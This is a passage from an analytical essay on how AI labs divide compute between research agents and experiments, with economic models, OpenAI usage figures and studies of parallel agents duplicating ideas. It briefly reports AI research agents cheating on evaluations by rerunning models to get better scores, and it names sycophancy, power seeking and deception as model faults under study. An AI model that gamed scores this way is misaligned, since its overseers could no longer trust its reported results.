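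OpenAI concludes that "compute remains valuable and flexible" when it introduces new controls, and adds that researchers described finding other uses for the chips. Those researchers probably had work waiting. The American Bazaar, citing a Financial Times report, says that OpenAI staff working outside language models had their requests for computing power refused or cut to amounts too small to test their ideas. OpenAI's figures cover only certain reinforcement learning work, so they don't show whether those teams got the Astra chips.

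The week in August came during a disrupted summer. Between 20 July and 6 August, most Astra-class computing power went to runs testing safety and security improvements, and some of those might have ended soon anyway. Teams working on other models were still recovering from the July shutdown, so they might have taken on more chips even without the new restriction. The July fall also shows that freed capacity can go unused for a while when a problem affects tools every team needs.

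An efficiency gain would have different effects from the restriction, which blocked one use of the chips without changing how much compute other tasks needed. Researchers therefore turned to work they had previously ranked lower, so refilling 85 per cent of the lost allocation may not have preserved 85 per cent of its research value. OpenAI also didn't have to choose between customers and researchers, because the chips in its figures were already being used for research.

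## Within research, do savings buy more AI instances or more experiments?

When AI agents become cheaper to run, a company should run more of them, but it can also use part of the saving for experiments. If research needs agents and experiments to grow together, the company should move some agent compute to experiments. If agents can replace experiments, it should cut experiments and run even more agents. Published estimates conflict on which case is closer to reality. OpenAI's researchers ran more of both in 2026, and their use of agents grew much faster than the company's spending on compute.

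### The best split of research compute

Suppose research output, R, depends only on AI labour and experiments, leaving human researchers aside. Let G be the compute that runs agents, E the compute for experiments, and a the amount of AI labour that one unit of compute provides. Economists often describe a process with two inputs by a constant-elasticity function:

R = [θ × (aG)^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − θ) × E^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

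Here θ is the weight on AI labour, whereas for customer demand it was the share of a saving that reaches the price. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is close to zero, doubling the number of agents achieves almost nothing unless experiments double too. When σ is above 1, research could continue with only one of the two inputs. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes (aG)^θ × E^(1 − θ).

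A company gets the most research from its compute when one more unit would add the same output in either use. Another unit for agents adds output in proportion to θ × a^((σ − 1)/σ) × G^(−1/σ), and another unit for experiments adds output in proportion to (1 − θ) × E^(−1/σ). Setting these equal and raising both sides to the power σ gives the best ratio of agent compute to experiment compute:

G/E = (θ/(1 − θ))^σ × a^(σ − 1)

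Suppose the best split of compute is 20 per cent for agents and 80 per cent for experiments, a ratio of 0.25. Each instance then comes to need only a quarter as much compute, so a quadruples. With θ unchanged, the best ratio is multiplied by 4^(σ − 1). At σ = 0.5 that factor is one half, so the ratio falls to 0.125 and agents get one ninth of the compute. The number of instances still rises 2.2-fold, because each unit of compute runs four times as many.

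| σ | Agents' share of compute | Instances | Experiments | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 6% | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.18× |
| 0.5 | 11% | 2.2× | 1.1× | 1.23× |
| 1 | 20% | 4× | 1× | 1.32× |
| 2 | 50% | 10× | 0.6× | 1.60× |

Output rises by much less than a factor of four in every row, because most of the compute goes to experiments, which still need as much compute as before. The company gets much of the benefit without changing the split. If agents keep 20 per cent of the compute, output rises by 18 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by 44 per cent at σ = 2, compared with 23 and 60 per cent under the best split.

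In the 100-unit company, agents had 8 units before the efficiency gain and experiments had 42. If research receives 12 more units and final training runs keep their 10, the split between agents and experiments depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.5, agents should get only 5.4 units, enough for 2.7 times their old work, and experiments should get 56.6, which is all 12 new units plus 2.6 taken from agents. At σ = 2, agents should get about 27 units, enough for 13 times their old work, and experiments should shrink to 35.

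Some efficiency gains also apply to experiments. If agents become a times as efficient and experiments b times, the best ratio is multiplied by (a/b)^(σ − 1). For a company that experiments mostly with reinforcement learning, which relies heavily on inference, b might be 2 when a is 4. Agents' best share would then be 15 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 33 per cent at σ = 2. If both became four times as efficient, the company would have no reason to change the split.

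New chips can also improve one use more than the other. Li estimates that an average unit of peak compute supports about 1.8 times as much agent work as it did a year earlier. If experiments depend only on peak arithmetic, the best share to give agents would fall from 20 to 16 per cent at σ = 0.5 and rise from 20 to 31 per cent at σ = 2.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. AI did little research work in most of that period, so their estimates measure how compute combines with human labour. Applying them to AI agents assumes that agents would combine with compute in the same way.

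The method compares wages with the price of compute. If companies minimise their costs, compute per employee is proportional to the ratio of wages to compute prices, raised to the power σ. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies would use about six times as much compute per employee at σ = 2.58, and the same amount as before at σ = 0.

The data are rough. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include staff who do no research. Wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI, job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu based compute prices on rental rates for the chips each company probably had at the time. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

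With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies bought so much more of it that wages made up a smaller share of their spending. Firms behave this way when they can substitute one input for another.

Their alternative replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each experiment takes more compute as models grow, so a company with ten times the compute and models ten times as large can run no more of them than before. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet spending shifted towards experiments, as one would expect if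 companies couldn't do without them.

After a fourfold gain in agent efficiency, the company that started by giving agents 20 per cent of its compute should raise their share to 69 per cent if σ = 2.58, but cut it to 6 per cent if σ = 0. Neither estimate of σ is reliable enough for the company to choose between those plans.

A serious problem with the near-frontier version is that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, because research compute is always one third of training compute in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The one-third figure also looks too low. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, so everything else took about nine times as much as those runs. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, σ wouldn't be affected, but it would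 be if the ratio changed as the companies grew.

The raw-compute version also has problems. If it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs wouldn't change the result, but the estimate falls from 2.58 to about zero. Using only the years from 2020 lowers the 2.58 estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, where a fixed supply of compute eventually limits progress.

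### Can a shortage of experiments stop progress?

If σ is below 1 and experiment compute is fixed, adding agents can speed up research only up to a limit. In a post, Epoch AI used this argument against forecasts of very rapid progress from software alone, citing a study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval that estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7.

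Tom Davidson's reply in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts by applying the manufacturing figure to AI. With that figure and equal weights on labour and compute, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as it is now. The ceiling is (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)) times the current speed, provided the weights match the inputs' current importance, and it rises steeply as σ approaches 1.

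| σ | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling with 20% weight on labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.25× |
| 0.71 | 6× | 1.7× |
| 0.83 | 32× | 3.1× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× | 9.3× |

Davidson's argument concerns σ, but the weights matter just as much. The ceilings are far lower in the last column, which uses the split between agents and experiments from the earlier example. Counting human researchers as labour would raise labour's weight and therefore the ceilings.

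Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and doubts that it is below 30. With abundant AI labour, a company could design better tests, make them smaller, stop unpromising runs early and improve every part of its software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent to running a smaller experiment. Davidson also notes that economists usually measure σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while forecasts of automated research rely on it holding over many factors of ten.

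Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms reorganise production when one input becomes plentiful. A factory might take years to do this, but Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. In his extreme example, agents replace experiments completely by working through a neural network's arithmetic themselves. This would be hopelessly impractical, but it shows that enough agents could, in principle, exceed the ceiling.

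His argument that economic studies count extra workers but not smarter or faster ones applies less well to efficiency gains. Lifland and Kokotajlo surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best. But cheaper inference mainly provides more copies of the same researcher. It provides better researchers only if the company uses the savings to let each copy reason for longer, and only to the extent that longer reasoning helps.

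Davidson concludes that σ probably lies between 0.83 and 1, a range in which a shortage of compute would matter little at first. But the exact value still makes a difference. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in AI labour would make research about 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83 and 32 times as fast at σ = 1.

Much of the dispute is about which experiments to count. Davidson argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. But Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. The frontier model also benefits from the better algorithms, so an experiment that keeps pace with it still takes the same fraction of the frontier model's compute.

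Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against a strict limit but weaker evidence against a partial one, because the number of researchers also grew and may have made up for the lost experiments.

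Small experiments are useful only if their results carry over to large models. Whitfill and Wu note that an algorithm that suits GPT-2 might be a bad choice for the much larger GPT-4. Suppose a company can trust tests that use a thousandth of the compute of its largest run. It could then run 1,000 tests with the compute for that one run. If an improvement appears only in tests that use at least a tenth of that compute, the company could run only 10. More agents could analyse those 10 tests more carefully, but their analysis couldn't reveal the improvement in smaller models.

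Whitfill and Wu assume that the ability to extrapolate from small experiments stays constant. If AI researchers became better at it than people, they could run more useful experiments with the same compute, and the limit would loosen as agents improved. A developer could measure this by comparing how accurately agents and human researchers predict the results of large runs from small ones.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

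OpenAI says its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. The figure equals 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day and includes the helper agents that other agents start, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. It measures running time, not how much research the agents complete.

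Researchers' use of agents has continued to rise. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's later figures, gives an increase from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

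OpenAI also values this use at its API prices, the list prices it charges software developers. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September figures.

| Daily use per researcher, at API prices | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

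In an October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson found that this use had recently been doubling roughly every month. The fourfold rise for the median researcher between mid-August and October fits that rate, although the rise from September to October, the last in the table, was only 62 per cent.

Experiments increased as well. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI says the increase coincided with wider use of Codex, but also with significant growth in its available compute. The additional compute alone could have increased the number of experiments.

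Agents are almost certainly taking a growing share of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending roughly triples each year, which is about 20 per cent growth in two months, while the median researcher's use of agents quadrupled in about two months. In the formula, if agents' share grows as they become cheaper, that would suggest a σ above 1. But agents also became better at research during 2026, which would raise θ and increase their best share at any σ. OpenAI's researchers were also still learning how to use agents, so the company may have started well below the best share.

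OpenAI found that the agents used most of their tokens in January to write code for research and its supporting systems. Technical help and monitoring of training runs have since grown notably, but high-level planning still accounts for very little of their token use. Code for new experiments needs compute to run, so this work probably increases the demand for experiments. An agent that plans research well could instead reduce that demand by ruling out poor ideas.

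Agents can save experiment compute directly by monitoring training runs. In a later update, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without help on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them. Suppose a company loses 10 per cent of its 80 units of experiment compute to runs that have already failed. If agents prevent half of that loss by catching failures early, experiments gain 4 useful units, the same as if the company had moved 4 units from elsewhere. The company gains compute overall if the monitoring uses less than 4 units.

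OpenAI also surveyed 101 research staff about what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. If staff considered the two losses equally harmful and σ between people and compute is 1, compute has about 1.4 times the weight of labour. This is close to Davidson's assumption of equal weights. The inference is rough because the answers are opinions about a short period, and the two median answers may have come from different people.

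### How many agents could the chips run?

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* cites Li's estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open models. These totals include chips that have not yet shipped, and assume that the memory is used to run agents rather than to train new models.

One company's research agents would get only a small part of that capacity. OpenAI had about 9 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If a company had the same share of the memory and used 8 per cent of that share for research agents, it could run 240,000 to 1.2 million of them.

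Current use is tiny by comparison. At 5.7 agent-workdays each, a hypothetical 2,000 researchers would keep an average of about 3,800 agents running around the clock. Today's agents may need more memory than those in the estimate, and there are fewer chips today, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Something other than chip supply, such as the time people need to review agents' work, probably limits how many agents researchers run.

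AI 2027 predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed, on 6 per cent of its compute. This prediction depends on large efficiency gains during 2027. If it is right, agents could contribute a lot to research while using only a small share of compute.

### Why API prices are not costs

The $2,400 a day is what an outside customer would pay at list prices, not what the agents cost OpenAI. An API price also has to cover profit and part of the cost of developing the model.

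The difference can greatly change how large the agent budget appears. At least half of OpenAI's researchers used $2,400 or more a day in October, and at least a tenth used $23,000 or more, so the average was at least about $3,300. If 2,000 researchers kept up that average all year, the total would be $2.4 billion at API prices. If OpenAI's research compute spending tripled from about $8 billion in 2025 to about $24 billion, agents would seem to take at least a tenth of it.

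Anthropic earned $6.84 for each dollar it spent serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's API prices exceed its serving costs by the same factor, the agents' $2.4 billion falls to about $350 million, or 1.5 per cent of research compute spending. Using $2.4 billion as the company's cost in the split formula would then overstate agent compute almost sevenfold. The true figures could be several times higher because $3,300 is only a minimum for the average.

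The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, ran about 100 Codex instances on his own open-source project and used 603 billion tokens in 30 days. At API prices this came to $1.3 million, or about $430 per instance per day, but OpenAI covered the bill. Requests averaged about 79,000 tokens, many of which may have been cached and so taken little compute to process.

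API prices can still affect OpenAI's decision. While customers are waiting, running an agent costs the company the revenue it could have earned by selling them the same chip time, so an agent may cost far more on a busy afternoon than at night.

### More instances, longer work or faster work

A company can also use a saving to have each instance work for longer, which makes sense if the instance would otherwise stop while still making good progress. If the company has many separate problems to solve, it makes sense to run more instances.

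Current agents tend to make their best progress early. METR (2026), a research group that tests what AI agents can do, notes that agents outperform people on small budgets but do worse than people on large ones. Suppose an agent makes a program 10 per cent faster with its first $100 of compute and only 2 per cent faster with the next $100. If another program needs the same work, spending the second $100 on another agent could make that program 10 per cent faster. METR expects agents eventually to keep up with people at any budget, which would make longer runs by a single agent look more worthwhile.

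Agents already do better on some tasks when they work longer. On the software task mentioned earlier, they succeeded 47 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort and 99 per cent at high effort. If two low-effort attempts cost the same as one high-effort attempt and their failures were independent, at least one would succeed 72 per cent of the time, and someone would still have to identify the correct answer. One high-effort attempt is clearly better here, but two low-effort attempts could be better if high effort succeeded only 60 per cent of the time.

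Splitting a long task into shorter ones doesn't always help either. In October, OpenAI's agents completed about 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight. Suppose a six-hour task has two three-hour halves, each with an independent 46 per cent chance of success. An agent would complete both only about 21 per cent of the time, so the company would do better to assign the whole task at once, with its 35 per cent chance. Splitting works better if a researcher checks the first half and has the agent repeat it until it is right, but this takes more of the researcher's time.

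Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's ability to do long tasks is improving more slowly than forecasters expected. He looks at the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than in AI 2027's original scenario or in extrapolations of METR's tests. If he is right, companies have more reason for now to spend savings on many short tasks.

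OpenAI's researchers seem to be running agents for more hours and using more computing power per hour. From mid-August to October, agent-workdays per researcher rose about 1.8-fold, while token use valued at API prices rose about fourfold for the median researcher and more than threefold at the 90th percentile. The dollar value of tokens used per agent-hour therefore roughly doubled. This comparison is imprecise because the workday figure is an average, while the dollar figures are for the median and 90th percentile. Some of the increase may also come from researchers switching to more expensive models or paying for faster service.

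A chip can run fewer AI instances at once if each one runs faster. At the speeds in SemiAnalysis' test, a GB300 chip could run about 13 fast agents or 103 slower ones. The slower agents take 1.8 times as long over each step, but together they produce more than four times as much text. They would be better for fixing 103 unrelated bugs, while a single fast agent would be better for a long proof in which each step depends on the last, because that work is hard to split between agents.

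## When do extra instances repeat each other's work?

Instances repeat each other's work most when they start from the same information, choose their own tasks and can't see one another's results. For example, a hundred agents looking for a better way to train a model may all try the same few methods, while agents fixing a hundred unrelated bugs rarely overlap. In small experiments, AI research agents often converged on a few methods. It is uncertain how much this would slow a company with thousands of agents, partly because some repetition is useful.

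### Duplicated research in economics

Many early models of growth through research predicted that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the record of industrialised economies contradicted this, and proposed a model that fits that record better. The model raises research effort to the power λ to allow for duplicated work. If λ is 1, ten times the effort gives ten times the output. If λ is 0.5, it gives only about 3.2 times the output (the square root of ten), and getting ten times the output takes a hundred times the effort.

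The 100-unit company could multiply its agent work by 19 if it gave agents all 30 units freed from serving customers. At λ = 0.5, that would multiply research output by only 4.4, even if experiments kept pace.

Economists call this loss the "stepping on toes" effect. In a patent race, for example, several firms secretly do the same research, and only the first to finish gets the patent. A single firm can avoid much of this duplication because its researchers can find out what their colleagues are doing. A company that runs its own AI instances is in a similar position if it can keep track of them all.

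The long-run record of economic growth can't settle the value of λ. In Jones's model, technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

where A is the level of technology, L is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent φ measures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. Once growth is steady, technology grows at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of research effort. Suppose effort grows 4 per cent a year and technology 2 per cent. Values of λ = 1 and φ = −1 fit these figures, but so do λ = 0.5 and φ = 0. If effort suddenly rose tenfold, technology would at first improve ten times as fast in the first case and 3.2 times as fast in the second. A forecaster therefore has to choose λ partly by judgement, or look for evidence from sudden changes in research effort.

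Estimates of λ from human researchers may also be wrong for copies of one model. A growing field has to recruit less experienced people, which lowers output per person even if nobody duplicates work. The thousandth copy of a model is as capable as the first, which suggests a higher λ. But copies also start with the same weights and may think of the same solution first, while people bring different training and experience, so λ could instead be lower. A company can also multiply its agents tenfold in months. Human research workforces have rarely grown that fast, so there is little precedent.

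### How a pool of ideas runs out

Suppose there are 200 ideas for improving a training method, and each instance picks one at random without knowing what the others picked. After n attempts, the expected number of different ideas is

200 × (1 − (1 − 1/200)^n)

Going from 20 attempts to 200 raises the number of ideas the instances find from 19 to about 127, equivalent to a λ of about 0.8. With 2,000 attempts they find nearly all 200 ideas, which is only 1.6 times as many as with 200 attempts and equivalent to a λ of about 0.2. Even in this simple case, λ falls as the instances use up the pool.

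Real instances probably try some ideas more often than others. The third column of the table assumes that 80 per cent of attempts go to one idea and the rest are spread equally across the other 199. The last column assumes perfect coordination, so no instance repeats an idea until the team has tried all 200.

| Attempts | Ideas found, all equally likely | Ideas found, one favourite | Ideas found, no repeats |
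|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 5 | 20 |
| 200 | 127 | 37 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 173 | 200 |

Instances with a favourite idea find far fewer ideas, but they gain more from the last tenfold increase in effort. Their total rises 4.7-fold because they had left so many ideas untried. So very similar outputs in a study don't by themselves imply a low λ.

Coordination helps most in the middle row, where it adds 73 ideas for the same number of attempts. With 20 attempts it adds only one, because accidental repeats are rare. With 2,000 attempts it adds none, because the instances have run out of new ideas. The company would then need a larger pool of ideas, perhaps from new experimental results or a better model.

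Rival companies can't coordinate this way. If five companies each made 200 attempts in secret, each would find about 127 ideas, but together they would have only 199 different ones. One perfectly coordinated company could find all 200 with 200 attempts, a fifth as many. So λ is probably lower for the whole industry than for one well-organised company.

These counts give every idea equal value. If the favourite idea is usually the best one, a team that keeps returning to it may lose very little.

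### Do copies of a model have the same ideas?

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), an early comparison of AI and human research ideas, recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing to write ideas and to review a mixture of human and AI ideas without knowing the source. Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible. A model could score well on novelty by producing much the same good idea again and again, so these ratings don't rule out repetition.

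*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models repeat themselves and each other. The study collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of more than 70 models, and gave detailed results for 25 of the models. Software scored how similar each pair of answers was in meaning, and randomly paired answers scored 0.1 to 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

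Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the repetition. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score highly even when their ideas differ. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs with different ideas typically scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. Some repetition remains after allowing for this, since 61 per cent of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The data also included no human answers for comparison, and people often compare time to a river too.

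In a new test of 15 models, 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors about time included a river, much like the favourite in the table. The models also produced 36 other comparisons, but most appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. This suggests that asking one instance for a list of different ideas can produce more variety, using less computing, than asking many instances for one idea each.

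Schaeffer and colleagues also tried rewording the request, for example by asking for an unexpected image. Across 12 topics, the wordings that worked best reduced the most common idea's share of the answers the researchers could classify from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The number of ideas barely changed, rising from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

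Writing metaphors is a limited guide to research because a research agent can run an experiment and revise its ideas based on the result, which is feedback that writing a metaphor doesn't provide.

### What happened when research agents worked in parallel

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

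The researchers compared two ways of starting a team. In one, a person gave each agent a different research direction, and in the other, the agents chose their own. Import AI (2026) describes the assigned directions as short and deliberately vague, such as combining two existing approaches. In both cases, agents could share findings on a forum and copy each other's code.

Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the proposals into 11 families of methods to track their variety. Agents that chose their own directions soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with assigned directions kept exploring more widely, improved faster and finished with a higher score. The comparison used only one team of nine agents for each approach, so luck could explain part of the difference.

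A later experiment found no lasting benefit from different starting points. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to correct ten faults in small models. For some faults, the agents converged strongly on one approach. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own unsycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 per cent trained it to prefer some answers over others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the published research the agents had read.

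They then tested starting points on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Seven teams began with no human idea, seven with one idea shared by all five agents, and seven with a different idea for each agent. Giving each agent a different idea broadened the search at first, to the equivalent of about 3.7 equally used families of methods, compared with 2.8 for teams with a shared idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half all the teams were down to about 1.3 families. The teams with no human idea had the highest average score, but the differences were within the margin of error.

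The second experiment has more teams per condition, so it is stronger evidence that different starting points can fail to help. But it tested only one problem, and its agents could abandon their assigned idea after giving it a fair try. The directions in the first experiment were also much vaguer, which may have left the agents more to explore. A company that wants lasting variety may have to keep assigning new directions, which takes more of a person's time than assigning them once at the start.

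Some of the convergence was probably sensible. On two of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues' agents switched to a different family of methods once it performed better. Across all ten, how widely the agents explored didn't correlate with their scores, which kept improving as variety declined slightly. Methods in the same family can still differ in important ways, so a team can make progress without switching families.

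Chen and colleagues also ran teams in which an AI judge rejected proposals that it found too predictable. On a 100-point scale, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. On the tests the agents were trying to score well on, these methods did at least as well as those from teams without the judge. In a separate audit, the new method for power seeking did much better than the one found without the judge, but the new method for sycophancy did worse. Rejecting predictable proposals can therefore lead to better methods, but it can also rule out a predictable method that works.

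### What coordination costs

A shared record lets agents build on each other's results and avoid ideas that others have already tried. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a team working on sycophancy, the team's best method closed 17.1 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3 per cent with the forum. They ran each version only once, so the benefit is uncertain.

If every agent reads every other agent's notes, total reading grows with the square of the team's size. Suppose each agent posts a 500-token note after every experiment. In a team of 10, each round of notes comes to 5,000 tokens, and the team reads 50,000 in total. In a team of 1,000, each agent reads 500,000 tokens and the team reads 500 million. Caching reduces the computation needed for many agents to read the same text, but such a long record could still leave an agent less room for its own work.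 A coordinating agent could summarize the record in 5,000 tokens, but it might omit a detail that would have prevented a repeated experiment.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Every team had the same computing budget as the single agent. In financial analysis, using a team with a coordinator raised success from 35 to 63 per cent. One agent could study news about regulation while another read a company's official filings and a third looked at its operations.

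On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. To craft a wall, for instance, one agent researched the recipe, another checked materials that every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting. A single agent could do the job in three steps. Across all the tasks and team designs, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

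Coordination also added turns. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a team with a coordinator took 28, and a team whose members also messaged one another took 44. In a separate test of teams of up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar figure for building web applications, where each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight.

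These figures help show whether a company should give a fixed amount of extra computing power to one agent or divide it among several. They don't set a general limit on the number of useful agents, because Kim and colleagues kept the computing budget fixed, so each extra agent left less for the others. A company that has just freed some computing power can add agents without taking any from existing ones. The tasks were also short, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning, so coordination took up a large part of the effort. In research that lasts for days, a few messages can be a much smaller share of the work.

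Using different models could enlarge the pool of ideas, but the gain may be small. Suppose a second model also has 200 ideas, half of them the same as the first model's. Together they have 300, but the extra 100 matter little until the team has tried most of the first model's ideas. The second model may also be worse at the work. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on a web research task. With a coordinator, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Without a coordinator, they scored 2 points higher, largely because of their stronger members.

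A shared record can also spread mistakes. Suppose faulty tests make a good idea look useless 20 per cent of the time. If one agent tests the idea and the others accept the result, the team drops a good idea 20 per cent of the time. If a second agent tests it independently and the team drops it only when both tests fail, that rate falls to 4 per cent.

Agents that work independently still make the same mistake if they all rely on a bad measure of success. Chen and colleagues had one team try to reduce a model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in the text it processes, with a single benchmark to measure progress. The winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 per cent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. More agents would probably have raised the score on the first benchmark without solving the wider problem.

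### When repetition is useful

Repeating an experiment helps a company check whether a promising result was luck. Suppose agents test 150 equally good methods, and random variation typically moves each score by 2 points (one standard deviation). The highest-scoring method will appear about 5 points better than it is. Testing the top ten methods again would remove most of that overestimate and add less than 7 per cent to the number of tests.

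Anthropic reports repeated runs for deception, one of the ten faults. The agents closed 82 per cent of the gap to a perfect score in one run and 85 per cent on average over several. Their success therefore didn't depend on one lucky run, although repeating runs on the same benchmarks can't reveal weaknesses in the benchmarks.

Repeated tests are misleading if agents report only the highest score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had run the same model again hoping for a better result. A company can prevent this by averaging all the scores or using a fresh test for the final comparison.

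Repetition also makes sense when success is rare but easy to check. If each attempt at a proof has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one proof. A program can check formal proofs, so the company can easily discard the failures. Running the attempts at the same time also gets an answer sooner, though it may use more computing power than running them one by one and stopping at the first success.

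Copies of a model may all fail on the same problems, which makes extra attempts less useful. Suppose a model can never solve half the problems in a set and has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of the others. Its average success rate is 5 per cent, but 100 attempts per problem would solve only about half the set. A different model, or the same model with new information, might help more than another 100 copies.

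A vote among copies can't replace a reliable check. If 40 per cent of copies give the right answer and 60 per cent give the same wrong one, a vote among many copies will almost always choose the wrong answer. If a program could recognise the right answer, checking five copies' answers would find it 92 per cent of the time. In Kim and colleagues' simplest team design, agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. These teams succeeded on 37 per cent of tasks, while single agents with the same computing budget succeeded on 47 per cent.

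How much repetition a company can tolerate depends partly on how much computing it takes to test an idea. Each method in Chen and colleagues' experiment needed about half an hour of training on one chip. If a test instead took 1,000 chips for a week, one accidental repeat would waste 168,000 chip-hours, and the company would have good reason to put far more effort into coordination before starting the run.

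## What besides computing power holds up extra instances?

Extra instances often have to wait for people to choose a direction or check results, the two limits with the strongest evidence. They may also have to wait for an earlier step, a long training run, new data or a shared system. More computing power relieves some of these limits, but it helps little when researchers already have more results than they can read.

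### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which eight are coding, testing and analysis that agents could do, and two are people deciding what to test and checking the results. If extra instances do the agents' part ten times as fast, that part takes 0.8 weeks and the whole project takes 2.8, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the agents finished instantly, the people would still need two weeks, so the project could go at most five times as fast.

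In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the speed of the whole rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

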